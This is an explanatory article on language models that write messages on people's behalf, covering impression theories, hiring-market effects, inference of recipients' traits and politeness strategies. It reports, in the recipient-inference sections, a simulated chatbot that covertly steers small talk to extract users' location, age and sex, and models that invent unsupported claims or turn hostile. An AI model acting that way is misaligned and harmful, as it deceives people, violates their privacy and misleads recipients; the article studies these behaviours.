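# Language models that tailor messages to their recipients: status, trust, attractiveness and persuasion

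## What it means for a language model to write on a person's behalf

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, one piece at a time. People use services built on these models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to draft or rewrite messages that they send under their own names. A sender can ask for a particular impression, such as competence or warmth, and can ask the model to tailor the message, which means fitting its content or tone to a particular reader.

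Suppose a doctoral student types: "I had flu this week and can't finish the chapter by Friday. Can I have until Tuesday?" The student asks a model to rewrite this for a supervisor, and gets:

> Dear Professor Lindqvist, I had flu this week and will not be able to finish the chapter by Friday. Could I send it to you on Tuesday instead? I apologise for the delay.

A friend has offered to proofread the same chapter, so the student asks for a second version:

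> Hi Sam! Flu flattened me this week, so the chapter won't be done by Friday. Okay if you get it Tuesday? Sorry to mess up your weekend!

The illness, the missed Friday and the proposed Tuesday are the same in both emails. The form of address, the directness of the question and the style of apology differ, and the email to Sam includes a guess about Sam's weekend that the student never supplied. The student spent a few seconds on each email. They come across as deferential and careful to the supervisor and breezy to Sam, though they may be both or neither.

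### The definition and its six dimensions

The usual name for this practice, AI-mediated communication (AI-MC), predates today's chatbots. *AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020) defined it as communication between people in which a computational agent modifies, augments or generates messages on a communicator's behalf to achieve a communicative or interpersonal goal. The paper extended the study of computer-mediated communication (CMC), which covers exchanges between people through networked devices. CMC research had assumed that a person composes the message, although the medium shapes it, and AI-MC drops that assumption. The paper used a textbook definition of AI as an agent that acts on its inputs to get the best expected outcome, however it reasons. AI-MC therefore includes both autocorrect and a language model that writes the whole email. *AI-Mediated Communication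 Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) still starts from the 2020 definition of AI-MC.

Talking to Siri or Alexa is not AI-mediated communication (AI-MC), because they represent no other individual. Hancock and colleagues also left out the algorithms that rank news feeds or filter email, because including everything that indirectly supports communication would make the field too broad to manage. A bot that talks to thousands of voters for a political candidate does count, since it stands in for a person.

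They described six dimensions along which such systems vary. Magnitude is the extent of the change, from a corrected spelling to an entirely new message. The student's emails are somewhere in the middle because they present the student's facts mostly in the model's words. Media type covers text, audio and video, and Naaman later added filters that shift a speaker's accent, in the talk *My AI must have been broken*. Synchronicity is whether the exchange happens live. The student has time to read an email draft and delete the line about the weekend, but would have much less time in a live chat.

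The optimization goal is the impression or outcome the system adjusts the message to achieve, such as seeming attractive, trustworthy, humorous or dominant. Both of the student's emails are meant to get four more days, but by making different impressions. Autonomy is how freely the system can act without supervision. Hancock and colleagues compared it to the relation between a principal and an agent in economics. With "smart replies", the short ready-made answers that Gmail offers, the user still picks one or ignores them all. As an example of high autonomy, they imagined software that carries on an online dating conversation with little input from the person it represents. Role orientation is whether the system works for the sender or the receiver. Most tools served senders, but a receiver could use one to look for emotion or deception in incoming messages. Professor Lindqvist might have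 a model summarise the day's email, which would remove the tone that the student's model had added.

The 2020 paper also anticipated the kind of writing in the example, predicting systems that would optimize messages to convey high status or appear trustworthy. It pointed to tools that already tailored messages to a specified recipient. Crystal used a recipient's social media profile to tell the sender how that person liked to be addressed. Respondable, made by the email company Boomerang, advised on the right tone for writing to one's boss. Both left the sender to act on the advice, whereas a language model can take in the profile and write the message in one step. The prediction about status had limited support, because the work cited for it analyzed formality in online text, and formality is at best a rough proxy for high status.

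### What readers learn from text, and what happens when the cues become cheap

Text removes voice, face and posture, and early theorists of computer-mediated communication concluded that it must make communication colder. In his 1992 social information processing theory, Joseph Walther proposed that people want to form impressions of each other whatever the medium, so in text they rely instead on what others write, how they write it and when they reply. Since text carries less information per exchange, impressions take longer to form.

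*Theories of Computer-Mediated Communication and Interpersonal Relations* (Walther, 2011), a review chapter, describes an experiment in which pairs discussed a controversial issue either face to face or by chat. The researchers privately told one member of each pair to act more friendly or less friendly, by any means they liked. Face to face, the partner's sense of affection depended mostly on tone of voice, then on body movement, and the words had no significant influence. In chat, specific verbal behaviours accounted for as much of the difference in perceived affection as the nonverbal ones had in person.

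In text, readers infer things about a writer from style, as they would from a face in person, and style is what a model rewrites. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of this information is lost. It had three models polish texts by people whose age, gender, politics, personality, empathy and moral values were known from independent data. The rewrites kept almost all of the meaning, but classifiers that predicted the writers' traits from the original texts did worse on the rewrites, losing about 0.06 on average on a score from 0 to 1. The score for age fell most, from 0.351 to 0.260, barely above the 0.244 of random guessing. The classifiers also more often mistook the writers of rewritten texts for older people, Democrats and people with less empathy.

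These were software classifiers, which may detect different things than human readers do. Newer models have long since replaced the ones used (GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro). The prompts were also neutral, such as "rephrase", whereas a sender who asks for warmth is trying to replace the cues rather than just letting them fade.

#### The hyperpersonal model

In 1996 Walther proposed that people can form warmer impressions of each other through text than in person. This hyperpersonal model has four parts: sender, receiver, channel and feedback.

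People who write messages can choose and edit what they show of themselves, which is called selective self-presentation, and their readers don't see them fidget or interrupt. Much of this self-presentation is indirect. In one experiment that Walther reports, participants had to make an online partner like or dislike them while the two chatted about hamburgers. Partners tended to like participants more when they agreed with them and shared their view of a favourite burger. Doing this well used to take social skill, because the sender had to guess which remark would please and then find the words. A model can do both, which should help less skilled writers more than skilled ones.

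People who receive a message fill in what they don't know about the sender, and they tend to idealize the sender if the first clues are favourable. A language model can make those clues favourable. Idealization presumably also requires the reader to believe the clues are the sender's own, and Hancock and colleagues left open whether people would scrutinize messages differently if they knew a machine had optimized them.

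People can delete and rewrite a typed message before sending it. Walther recorded students' typing as they wrote to someone they believed to be a professor, a fellow student or a high-school student. They generally edited more for a more desirable partner, although men edited more for a male high-school student than for a male peer or professor. Outside raters found more affection in the more heavily edited messages. With a language model, polish no longer depends on how long the sender spends, so a quick email to a professor can read like a third draft. The model can also polish messages in live chat, where people rarely had time to do so themselves.

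Sender and recipient each respond to a flattering version of the other, and this feedback may lead each to become more like the version the other addresses. Walther borrowed this idea from a 1977 telephone experiment in which men saw a photograph, supposedly of the woman they were about to call. The men who expected an attractive partner behaved differently, and outside judges who heard recordings of the calls also rated the women's personalities differently. When a model writes the sender's messages, the recipient responds warmly to a persona that the sender only approved. If senders grow into that persona, this would be an identity shift, a change in how people see themselves after presenting themselves in a certain way.

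The hyperpersonal model's predictions call for some caution. Walther acknowledged that researchers had seldom tested its four parts together and had only recently begun to study feedback. AURA Lab's student summary, *Hyperpersonal Model*, adds that the theory does not always specify when one mechanism outweighs another, and that the effects it describes weaken when communication includes photographs and video. In long-term online teams, seeing a partner's photograph could reduce the intimacy that had developed through text.

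#### Warranting

Readers who idealize a sender can still look for information that the sender does not control. Warranting theory, which Walther and Malcolm Parks introduced in 2002, holds that the less a person could have manipulated information about themselves, the more weight others give it. In a test with mock Facebook profiles, friends' comments about the profile owner's looks carried more weight than the owner's own claims. The results were less clear when the test was repeated with extraversion instead of looks.

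Self-descriptions had little warranting value even before language models, and making them easier to improve should lower that value further. Hancock and colleagues also raised the opposite possibility, that readers might see a computer-generated profile as more objective than one the person wrote.

Experiments so far do not settle whether AI involvement changes how people judge the person using it. *Revisiting Warranting Theory in AI-Mediated Communication* tested hotel reviews on 461 and then 444 people. It found that attributing a review to an AI writer hurt impressions of the reviewer, and that the effect was larger for independent reviewers than for hotel managers reviewing their own hotels. This fits warranting theory, since independent reviewers had more credibility to lose. In *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures*, Long, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 817 US adults professional-style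 headshots, some of them AI-generated. Participants rated the AI images higher in quality than professional photographs of the same people, though a label disclosing the AI lowered those ratings. On average, neither the AI's involvement nor the label significantly changed how trustworthy or socially attractive the person seemed. The results may differ because a better picture leaves the face much as it was, whereas rewriting a message changes the words by which the reader judges the sender.

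For the student, a doctor's note would carry more warrant than either email, and no amount of rewriting affects it.

#### Signalling

In signalling theory, which comes from economics and biology, a signal is reliable when faking it isn't worthwhile. Judith Donath applied the theory to online talk. She called cues like an animal's huge horns assessment signals, because the animal must be strong to carry them. A typed claim to be strong is a conventional signal, which is easy to fake. Walther objected that some qualities do come through reliably in text, because it was hard to imagine someone seeming articulate or funny online without being so. That was a good objection in 2011, but language models now let people borrow fluency, and perhaps some wit, so seeming articulate or funny in text has become closer to a conventional signal.

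The clearest evidence of what happens when language models write for people comes from Freelancer.com, where workers bid for one-off jobs with a price and a short written proposal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measured how closely each proposal for a coding job fitted the job posting. Before language models came into wide use, a proposal one standard deviation more customized improved a worker's chances as much as a bid $26 lower, a substantial amount when bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers had reason to value customization, because it reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would finish the job. After language models spread, employers were willing to pay much less for customization, and it stopped predicting successful completion.

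Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied a one-click letter writer that the same site launched in April 2023 for members on its higher-priced plans. Access to the tool made letters more tailored, and the people who had tailored least beforehand gained most. The correlation between tailoring and hearing back from an employer then fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers could not tell which letters had been written with it, so a worker who still spent an hour on a letter benefited less from it. Employers relied more on the site's reputation scores, which favours people who already have a record there.

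How much harm this does is less certain. Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which written proposals carry no information, and found that employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Cui and colleagues studied the actual market up to September 2023 and found no change in total hiring, job completion or wages. Both results can be right, because only about 17% of the letters in Cui and colleagues' data came from the tool, and total hiring can stay the same even if different workers get the work.

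Readers of everyday messages seem much slower than employers to adjust to AI writing. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, showed 647 Americans an email from "Alex", which was a thank-you note, feedback on a project or one of two job applications. Participants who were told nothing about how the email was written judged Alex as favourably as those who were told that Alex had written every word, even though 46% of all participants had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. The scenarios were hypothetical and each participant saw only one email, whereas an employer on Freelancer.com can compare about fifty bids for a job. Experience probably matters too, since the drop that Cui and colleagues measured was larger among employers who had hired recently.

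Hancock and colleagues had suggested that readers might stop learning anything about the sender from style, or might go on attributing everything to the sender, as they blame the writer and not the spellchecker for a misspelling. Which of these happens at present seems to depend on whether anything prompts the reader to think about AI. When human and AI profiles are mixed, readers can lose trust in the ones they suspect an AI wrote, a result called the Replicant Effect. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) also reports that people treat a message labelled AI-assisted as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character.

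### Writing for a person and speaking as a machine

In AI-mediated communication (AI-MC), a person sends the message and has to live with its effects. Much of the research on warm or persuasive machine text instead studies messages that a model writes as itself, with no human sender. For example, *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) found that people felt closer to an AI that came across as warmer and more competent. This does not show that people would feel closer to a human sender who used the same sentences.

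*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies in which a total of 492 German students exchanged answers to increasingly personal questions with a partner. The partner's answers were pre-written, some by people and some by a language model playing invented students. When participants believed the partner was human, the model's answers to the more personal questions created more closeness than the human ones, apparently because the model's answers disclosed more. When participants believed the partner was an AI, they wrote shorter replies and felt less close, though some closeness still developed.

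Findings carry over best from the condition in which readers took machine text for a human's, because that condition resembles AI-MC. If certain wording makes an unsuspecting reader feel closer to its author, it should do much the same when a real person sends it. But a real sender's disclosures, unlike the invented students', have to be true, or at least remain believable when the sender and reader meet.

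Findings about how people react when told they are talking to an AI carry over poorly to messages a friend used an AI to write, because only in the second case does the label bear on the friend's effort or sincerity. Some studies find that labels hardly matter. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), participants preferred AI-written relationship advice to human advice whichever source the label named. But about 31% of them failed a check on whether they remembered the task information, so the labels may have been too easy to miss. Readers can also use good advice whoever wrote it, whereas the value of an apology depends largely on who wrote it.

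When a model writes on a person's behalf, it can affect that person as well as the recipient. When a model speaks for itself, there is no separate sender to affect. In some persuasion experiments, a chatbot argues for a policy. The findings about arguments and evidence probably also apply to messages that a person sends, but the findings about trust in the speaker may not.

### Prompts, training and measures of success

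Users and developers can steer a model's writing with prompts or fine-tuning. A prompt is the text someone gives the model at the moment of use, such as "rewrite this for my supervisor, formal but friendly". It changes the output without changing the model. Fine-tuning changes the model by continuing its training on chosen material. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate examples, such as extension requests that supervisors granted. Preference optimization trains the model on pairs of texts, one marked as better, so that it favours the better kind.

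A reward model is a separate model that scores candidate replies. In research on persuasion, the score predicts how much a reply will change a reader's mind. Developers can train the writing model to produce replies that score higher, or have it produce a dozen replies and keep the one that scores best. Anyone can write a prompt, but training requires technical access to a model and data about which messages worked.

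Whether a message worked depends on the measure. Attitude change is the difference a message makes to a person's stated position, often given in percentage points. Researchers commonly ask people to rate their position from 0 to 100 before and after reading, then compare them with a control group. If readers move six points and the control group moves one, the message's effect is five points. Perceived persuasiveness is a reader's rating of how convincing a message is. This rating is quicker to collect but can mislead, because people may call an argument convincing when they already agreed with it, or admire it without changing their position.

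The outcome that matters to the student is whether Professor Lindqvist allows the extra days, and neither measure quite captures that. If the student mainly wants to seem conscientious, though, the outcome is the professor's impression, which a rating measures directly.

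## How a model infers who the recipient is

To fit a message to its reader, a language model needs some estimate of who the reader is. For the student's two emails it had little more than "supervisor" and "friend". Recipient inference means estimating a reader's traits, role or preferences from whatever evidence there is: a description from the sender, the recipient's past writing, the conversation under way, or notes stored from earlier conversations. (A few experimental systems also use physiological sensors, which come up later with the evidence on persuasion.)

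Most of the research is on chatbots that estimate the traits of the person typing. Professor Lindqvist is not in the student's conversation, so the model has only what the student types or pastes in. It will usually have less evidence about Lindqvist than about the student, and Lindqvist can't correct the model's estimates.

### A profile supplied by the sender

The simplest source of information about a recipient is a description, such as "professor, 58, Swedish". The model fills in the rest from patterns in its training data. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, tested this using 1,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, an international poll about social values. They gave seven models each respondent's age, education, occupation, continent, socioeconomic status and immigration status, then had the models answer 55 of the survey's questions. For five of the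 seven, the profile brought the answers closer to the respondent's own. The average correlation rose from 0.336 to 0.605 for Llama-3.1-70B, but only from 0.584 to 0.613 for GPT-5.1.

The improvement came with stereotyping, meaning that the models replaced individuals' answers with those typical of their group. For each respondent, the researchers checked whether the model's answers were closer to the group's typical answers than the respondent's own were. Ordinary variation between people would produce this about 50% of the time, but it happened for 55% to 83% of respondents in the five models that benefited from profiles. Some of this is unavoidable, because a model that has only someone's age and job can hardly do better than guess what is typical. But gains in accuracy can't fully explain the stereotyping, because Qwen2.5-7B became less accurate with the profile and still moved 69% of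 respondents closer to their group's typical answers.

Models generally stereotyped people less when they learned about them from a conversation instead of a profile. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the profile with a chat in which the same facts came up gradually, GPT-5.1's stereotyping rate fell from 81% to 32%, while its correlation with respondents' real answers slipped to between 0.54 and 0.57. GPT-5 had played the respondents in those chats, which may have affected GPT-5.1's result in particular. On 80 real conversations, stereotyping also fell in three of the four models tested. A student who wants the model to avoid caricaturing Lindqvist, a Swedish professor, would probably do better to paste in one of Lindqvist's emails than to state Lindqvist's age and nationality.

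A sender might instead supply a few personal facts. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about an invented person and asked for texts such as a dating profile, a gift suggestion and a letter of recommendation. A separate model then checked every claim about the person against the three facts, allowing one step of common sense. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of claims had no such support. The share was 29% for dating profiles and 48% for recommendation letters, which call for specific achievements even if the model was given none. The count includes guesses that happened to be true, so it measures how often the models went beyond the facts, not how often they were wrong.

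When Sun and colleagues asked the same models to list what they could infer from the three facts, the checker found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences incorrect. The models could therefore keep to the evidence when inference was the task, although they mostly failed to do so when writing something else. A sender could ask for the list before the letter, but the study did not test that approach.

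### Past posts and messages

A sender or a company can also give the model text that the recipient wrote earlier, as researchers did with posting histories in a field experiment on Reddit's ChangeMyView forum (discussed later). In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) made the best-known early measurement of how well models infer personal attributes from such text. They collected comments from 520 Reddit accounts and asked nine models to infer eight attributes of each writer. GPT-4 was the most accurate, with 85.5% of its first guesses correct. It did best on sex (98%) and place of birth (93%), and worst on education (68%) and income (63%).

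GPT-4 could often infer details about a writer from small cues. For example, it placed one writer in Melbourne from a complaint about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre drivers make there. Its accuracy on location was still about 55%, down from about 86%, after a commercial anonymizing tool removed explicit place names.

The 85.5% figure probably overstates how well GPT-4 would have done on an arbitrary person. The researchers had no record of who the writers were, so they read the comments, labelled the attributes they could work out, and scored the models only on labels they were fairly certain of. The test therefore excluded attributes that left no trace in the comments.

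Personality is harder to infer than demographics. Psychologists often describe it with the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Peters and Matz had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimate these traits from Facebook posts, and the estimates correlated with the writers' own questionnaire scores at 0.29 to 0.33, according to *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026). A correlation of 0.3 accounts for about 9% of the differences between people. The same paper cites a later study of written text that found correlations of roughly 0.25 to 0.40. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025), which reviews this research, reports a correlation of about 0.45 when a chatbot interviewed people to assess them, and the lowest correlations when it behaved as an ordinary assistant.

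In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, Shang, Cutrell and colleagues (2026) used a model to infer the communication habits of 20 employees from 90 days of each person's workplace chats and meeting transcripts. The model first searched this text for examples of each of 23 habits, such as talkativeness or humour. It then used the examples to rate 92 statements, such as "I like to talk a lot", from 1 to 5. The researchers wanted to help an AI agent write in the employee's style, but the same procedure could profile a recipient.

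The model's ratings matched the employees' own exactly in 24% of cases, compared with 20% expected from random guessing. The average error was 1.39 points. The profiles were better at ranking a person's habits from strongest to weakest, with an average correlation of 0.39. Self-ratings are an imperfect standard, and after seeing the evidence, participants moved toward the model's rating in about 18% of their reviews. The model also rated people too favorably, overrating how precise they were by 1.69 points on average.

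### The conversation under way

A model can infer many personal attributes from a single conversation. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model inferred an average of nine attributes from each of 240 synthetic conversations, and 76.5% of its first guesses were correct. A chatbot can also deliberately draw out personal information. Staab and colleagues simulated one that secretly steered friendly small talk toward the user's home, age and sex. It guessed these correctly 59% of the time, although the simulated users had instructions not to reveal them.

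#### Estimating what the reader knows

David, Meidan and colleagues (2025) built ProfiLLM, a system that keeps a running estimate of how much a chatbot user knows about computers, so that a support bot could choose vocabulary to suit them. It divides the field into 23 topics and starts everyone at 3 out of 5 on each. When a user sends a message, a model identifies its topics and scores the knowledge it shows. "How can I decrypt .locky files encrypted by ransomware?" would get a 5 for malware, while "My PC wants money to free my locked files" would get a 2.

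The system then combines the latest score with its previous estimate:

new estimate = α × latest score + (1 − α) × previous estimate

The weight α = 0.8 / (1 + 0.1i) shrinks with each message i, so early messages move the estimate most and it gradually settles. One tester described checking file permissions before asking for help. The model scored that message 2.75, which moved the estimate from 3 to 2.8. The tester's questionnaire score was 2.66.

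A single message reduced the average error in estimates of expertise by 65% for novices and 55% for advanced users, but raised it by 75% for intermediate users. Novices and experts are easier to recognize by their vocabulary. The default estimate of 3 is also already close to correct for intermediate users, so a noisy first score is more likely to make it worse. Over longer conversations, the average error for each area of computing settled between 0.3 and 0.65 points. But nearly all of these users were simulated, and the only test with humans had five engineering students.

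#### Inferring a trait compared with being told it

In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique (2026) tested how well a model adapts to a customer's personality when it has to infer it, compared with when it is told. One model played a customer booking a hotel or restaurant, and another played the booking assistant. Each customer had one of ten traits, which were the high and low ends of each Big Five dimension. The assistant received either no trait information, an instruction to adapt to whatever personality the customer showed, or the trait itself with a description. Across 9,000 conversations, two other models rated from 1 to 5 how well the assistant's tone, pacing, reassurance and recommendations suited the customer.

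| Customer's trait | No trait information | Inferred from conversation | Trait given outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraverted | 2.02 | 3.46 | 4.74 |
| Neurotic | 2.65 | 3.82 | 4.17 |
| Disagreeable | 1.29 | 1.81 | 3.17 |
| Introverted | 2.18 | 2.27 | 2.53 |
| Emotionally stable | 2.71 | 2.71 | 2.76 |
| Closed to experience | 2.20 | 2.09 | 2.31 |
| Average of all ten traits | 2.22 | 2.70 | 3.40 |

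Inference raised the average by 0.48 points, about 40% of the 1.18-point increase from labelling the trait. This percentage compares changes in the assistant's behaviour. The study did not test how often the assistant identified the trait.

Adaptation was strongest for traits with obvious conversational markers, such as an anxious customer's hesitation or an extravert's chattiness, which give the assistant something to respond to. Introverted and closed customers wrote about seven words per turn, compared with 12 to 37 for the others. When the judges chose each customer's three most evident traits, they listed introversion for 28% of the introverts, slightly below the 30% expected by chance. Brief, plain messages also resemble a model's default manner, so it is easy to mistake a quiet person for a calm one. One judge classified every simulated customer without an assigned personality as either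 stable or conscientious.

The assistants barely adapted to introverts even when told about them, so missing cues can't be the whole reason. The assistants may have had no distinct way of treating a reserved customer, or the judges may not have noticed it, since leaving someone alone is hard to see in a transcript.

Assistants that were told the customer's trait did not always have better conversations than those that inferred it. The judges thought the customer would prefer the inferring assistant in 52% of pairs and the informed one in 43%. When Qwen3 and Gemini were told that a customer was disagreeable, they tended to become hostile in return. Both kinds of adaptation also led to more unsupported claims. Truthfulness fell from 4.71 out of 5 without adaptation to 4.61 with inference and 4.54 with the label. No real customers took part, but on 175 pairs human raters agreed with the judges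 59% of the time, more often than they agreed with each other (47%).

### Stored memory

Many chatbots keep notes between conversations, and these can go well beyond facts. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of ChatGPT's memory, cites an entry recording that a user fears failure, particularly in major career decisions. Such notes usually describe the chatbot's user, and they describe a recipient like Lindqvist only if the student has talked about the professor before.

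Zhang, Liu and August (2026) examined how reliably a model can extract notes of this kind in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*. They had Llama-3.3-70B read a user's past chats and list the user's lasting attributes, with a reason and a confidence score for each. They discarded attributes scoring below 0.4, merged duplicates, and asked human annotators to judge the rest. The share of attributes that annotators found problems with was 22 percentage points higher for real conversations than for synthetic ones. Filtering by the model's stated confidence evidently had not removed the weak guesses, and the gap is a reason to discount the accuracy figures from simulated users above.

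Of the attributes that annotators were unsure about, 54% were overgeneralizations, such as inferring from one translation request that someone is learning French. Another 16% came from confusing the task with the person. For example, when asked for a fictional cover letter, the model recorded that the user had five years of marketing experience. This second mistake is likely in ghostwriting, because people often ask a chatbot to write as, or about, someone else. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier to flag doubtful attributes and sent those back to the model for revision, which raised the share that annotators accepted from 58% to above 90% in a test on 250 attributes.

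Without such a check, errors can pile up. In a pilot by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.5's notes grew from about 18 inferred attributes to 125 over eight rounds of conversation. It kept "urban professional lifestyle" even after the person described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The pilot used only two invented people. It also instructed the models to retain old attributes, so the growth is unsurprising, but no model withdrew an inference because later evidence contradicted it. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) avoided part of this problem by having a model infer the user's attributes afresh every five sessions, using summaries of the conversations and without seeing its previous answers.

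### Reading the estimate inside the model

A model can also form an estimate of its user without writing it down. As it processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses those numbers to predict something, such as the user's age group.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes on LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model, using synthetic conversations with known user attributes. After the user's last message, they added the words "I think the age of this user is", or the equivalent for gender, education or socioeconomic status, and read the model's activations at that point. On synthetic conversations held back from training, the probes identified the user's attributes correctly 94% to 98% of the time.

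TalkTuner is a dashboard that shows a model's estimates of the user's traits beside the chat and lets the user change them. Nineteen people tried it while asking for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time. Over all turns, accuracy was 70% for men and 59% for women.

Adding a chosen set of numbers to the model's activations shifts its estimate of the user, for example toward "low socioeconomic status", without changing the user's words. This changed the content of the replies as well as their tone. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first offered direct and connecting flights, but with the status estimate set to low, it replied that there were no direct flights. One participant asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives and got only eight days after making the same change. Three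 participants got more detailed answers when they set their gender to male.

LLaMa2Chat is an old model, and newer work suggests that test scores can overstate how well probes work. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026, *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*) trained probes on prompts that explicitly stated the user's attributes. On a scale from 0 to 1, these probes scored at least 0.98 on similar prompts but only about 0.4 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations reached about 0.7. The scores of 0.4 and 0.7 measure agreement with the model's own estimate of the user, which may be wrong.

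Holmov and colleagues also found a way to overwrite the estimate that changed 78% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers about the targeted attribute, compared with 21% for a standard method. It also changed 37% of the answers about attributes they had not targeted, so changing a model's estimate of someone's income may also change its estimate of their education.

### What a wrong guess costs

A chatbot's inferences about its own user can lead to worse answers and sometimes insult the user. One man in the TalkTuner study kept getting suggestions for dresses because the model had classed him as female, although he had said nothing about his gender. A woman who got better answers when the model treated her as male said it made her sad that the right settings did not match her profile. Both could at least see the model's estimate and change it.

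The recipient of an email doesn't see the model's estimate or the alternatives. If the model infers that Lindqvist is a stickler because professors often are, Lindqvist gets a stiff email and may conclude that the student is distant. The sender suffers the consequences and is also responsible for anything the model made up, such as an achievement in a recommendation letter. The student could catch an invented fact by rereading the draft, but a wrong assumption about the recipient may show only as a slightly odd tone.

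Recipients who write little are at particular risk of being misjudged, because a system can treat a lack of evidence for a trait as evidence that they lack it. The workplace system of Shang and colleagues scored a habit as absent when it found no examples of it. This worked for anger, where several participants agreed that they never snapped at colleagues, but it would work badly for warmth or humour in someone who seldom writes.

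Personalization often brings only a small benefit to weigh against these risks. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, human raters judged personalized replies no better than generic ones in 55% of cases, even though the model had relevant attributes to use.

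## How prompts adapt tone to the recipient

A language model has to turn information about the recipient into wording, and linguists studied how people do this long before such models existed. *Universals in language usage* (Brown and Levinson, 1978) found close parallels in how speakers of three unrelated languages phrase things politely. The paper bases its theory on "face", a person's public self-image. Requests, criticisms and refusals threaten face, so speakers soften them.

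*Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) summarises the four strategies in politeness theory. A speaker can make a request directly ("Read this by tomorrow"), affirm the listener (positive politeness), play down the imposition (negative politeness), or only hint at the request.

### A formula for politeness

Brown and Levinson proposed that the choice depends on how heavy the request is:

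W = D + P + R

W is the weight of the request, D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is the size of the imposition. Speakers use more cautious strategies as the weight of the request increases.

Hoebe (2001), in *Predicting Politeness Strategies in English Conversation*, added numbers to Brown and Levinson's factors. Hoebe scored distance and power from 0 to 3 and imposition from 1 to 3, since every request imposes at least a little. Suppose an employee wants someone to read a ten-page report by tomorrow, a medium imposition. The employee could ask a colleague at the next desk or a director they have met a few times.

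| Recipient | Distance (D) | Power (P) | Imposition (R) | Weight (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Director | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |

Hoebe placed the strategies on the same scale, with directness at 1, positive politeness at 4, negative politeness at 6 and hinting at 9. The colleague's 3 is closest to positive politeness: "You're good at spotting holes in an argument. Could you read my report before tomorrow?" The director's 7 is closest to negative politeness: "I realise this is very short notice, but might you have time to look at my report before tomorrow?"

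If the report were fifty pages long, R would rise to 3 and the director's total to 8, which is closest to hinting. The employee might mention only that the report is due and nobody has read it. Hinting is risky in an email because a busy director could easily miss it. Adding the factors also treats them as interchangeable, so a powerless stranger (D = 3, P = 0) and a powerful close friend (D = 0, P = 3) get the same total.

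Hoebe tested the formula on three radio plays by Tom Stoppard, comparing the politeness it predicted for each character with the politeness of their lines. The correlation was 0.85, but Hoebe had multiplied both scores by the character's number of utterances, which inflates the correlation because talkative characters score high on both. Predicted and actual politeness differed significantly in scenes with fewer than ten utterances, and a short email is more like those scenes than like a long conversation. In *The Brown and Levinson theory revisited*, Song (2017) tested people from American, East Asian and Latin American backgrounds and found that the size of the imposition had no statistically significant effect on their judgements of politeness. The formula is therefore more useful as a list of factors to consider than as a way to calculate politeness.

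### From tone menus to detailed instructions

A user can tell a model who the recipient is, how well they know each other and what the message requests: "Ask our director, whom I've met a few times, to read ten pages by tomorrow." Many writing products collect less information. *PersonaMail* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the tone controls in email tools and found that most offer a fixed list. MailMaestro, Friday Email and Wordtune let the user pick a tone such as "professional", "friendly" or "urgent", and have buttons that lengthen, shorten or rewrite a selected passage. WriteMail links styles to public figures, with options such as "Elon Musk (Innovative)". MailMaestro can also store templates with slots for names and addresses, but these preserve an email's content rather than how it was adapted to a particular reader.

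A tone label such as "professional" would suit both a colleague and a director, so it does little to distinguish them. Yao and colleagues had eight people try several tools, and seven found the fixed tone categories too rigid or not expressive enough. Writing a detailed prompt was also hard. One participant told the model that the recipient was a "best friend" but left out the history that made the friendship close, and got a draft with the wrong tone.

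Some research tools ask users about their relationship with the recipient. *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (Miura, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2025) describes ResQ, which turns an incoming email into multiple-choice questions and drafts a reply from the answers. ResQ also has a field for the relationship between sender and recipient, along with controls for tone, style and length. In experiments with 12 and 8 people, replying this way was more efficient than writing prompts, and the emails were no worse. The experiments compared whole methods of replying, so they do not show how much the relationship field contributed.

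#### How PersonaMail works

PersonaMail collects much more information. Yao and colleagues reviewed 97 papers and identified 14 factors that affect tone. Two of these, familiarity and power or status, correspond to Brown and Levinson's distance and power. Others include the type of relationship, cultural context, age, the purpose of the message and the emotions the sender wants to evoke or avoid.

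Suppose a user has accepted a dinner invitation from a senior professor and now wants to withdraw. The user types the task without specifying a tone, and PersonaMail shows the factors that seem relevant, with suggested answers. The user might select "familiar" and add that the two are not close enough to discuss personal matters. A language model then drafts the email from the task and the answers.

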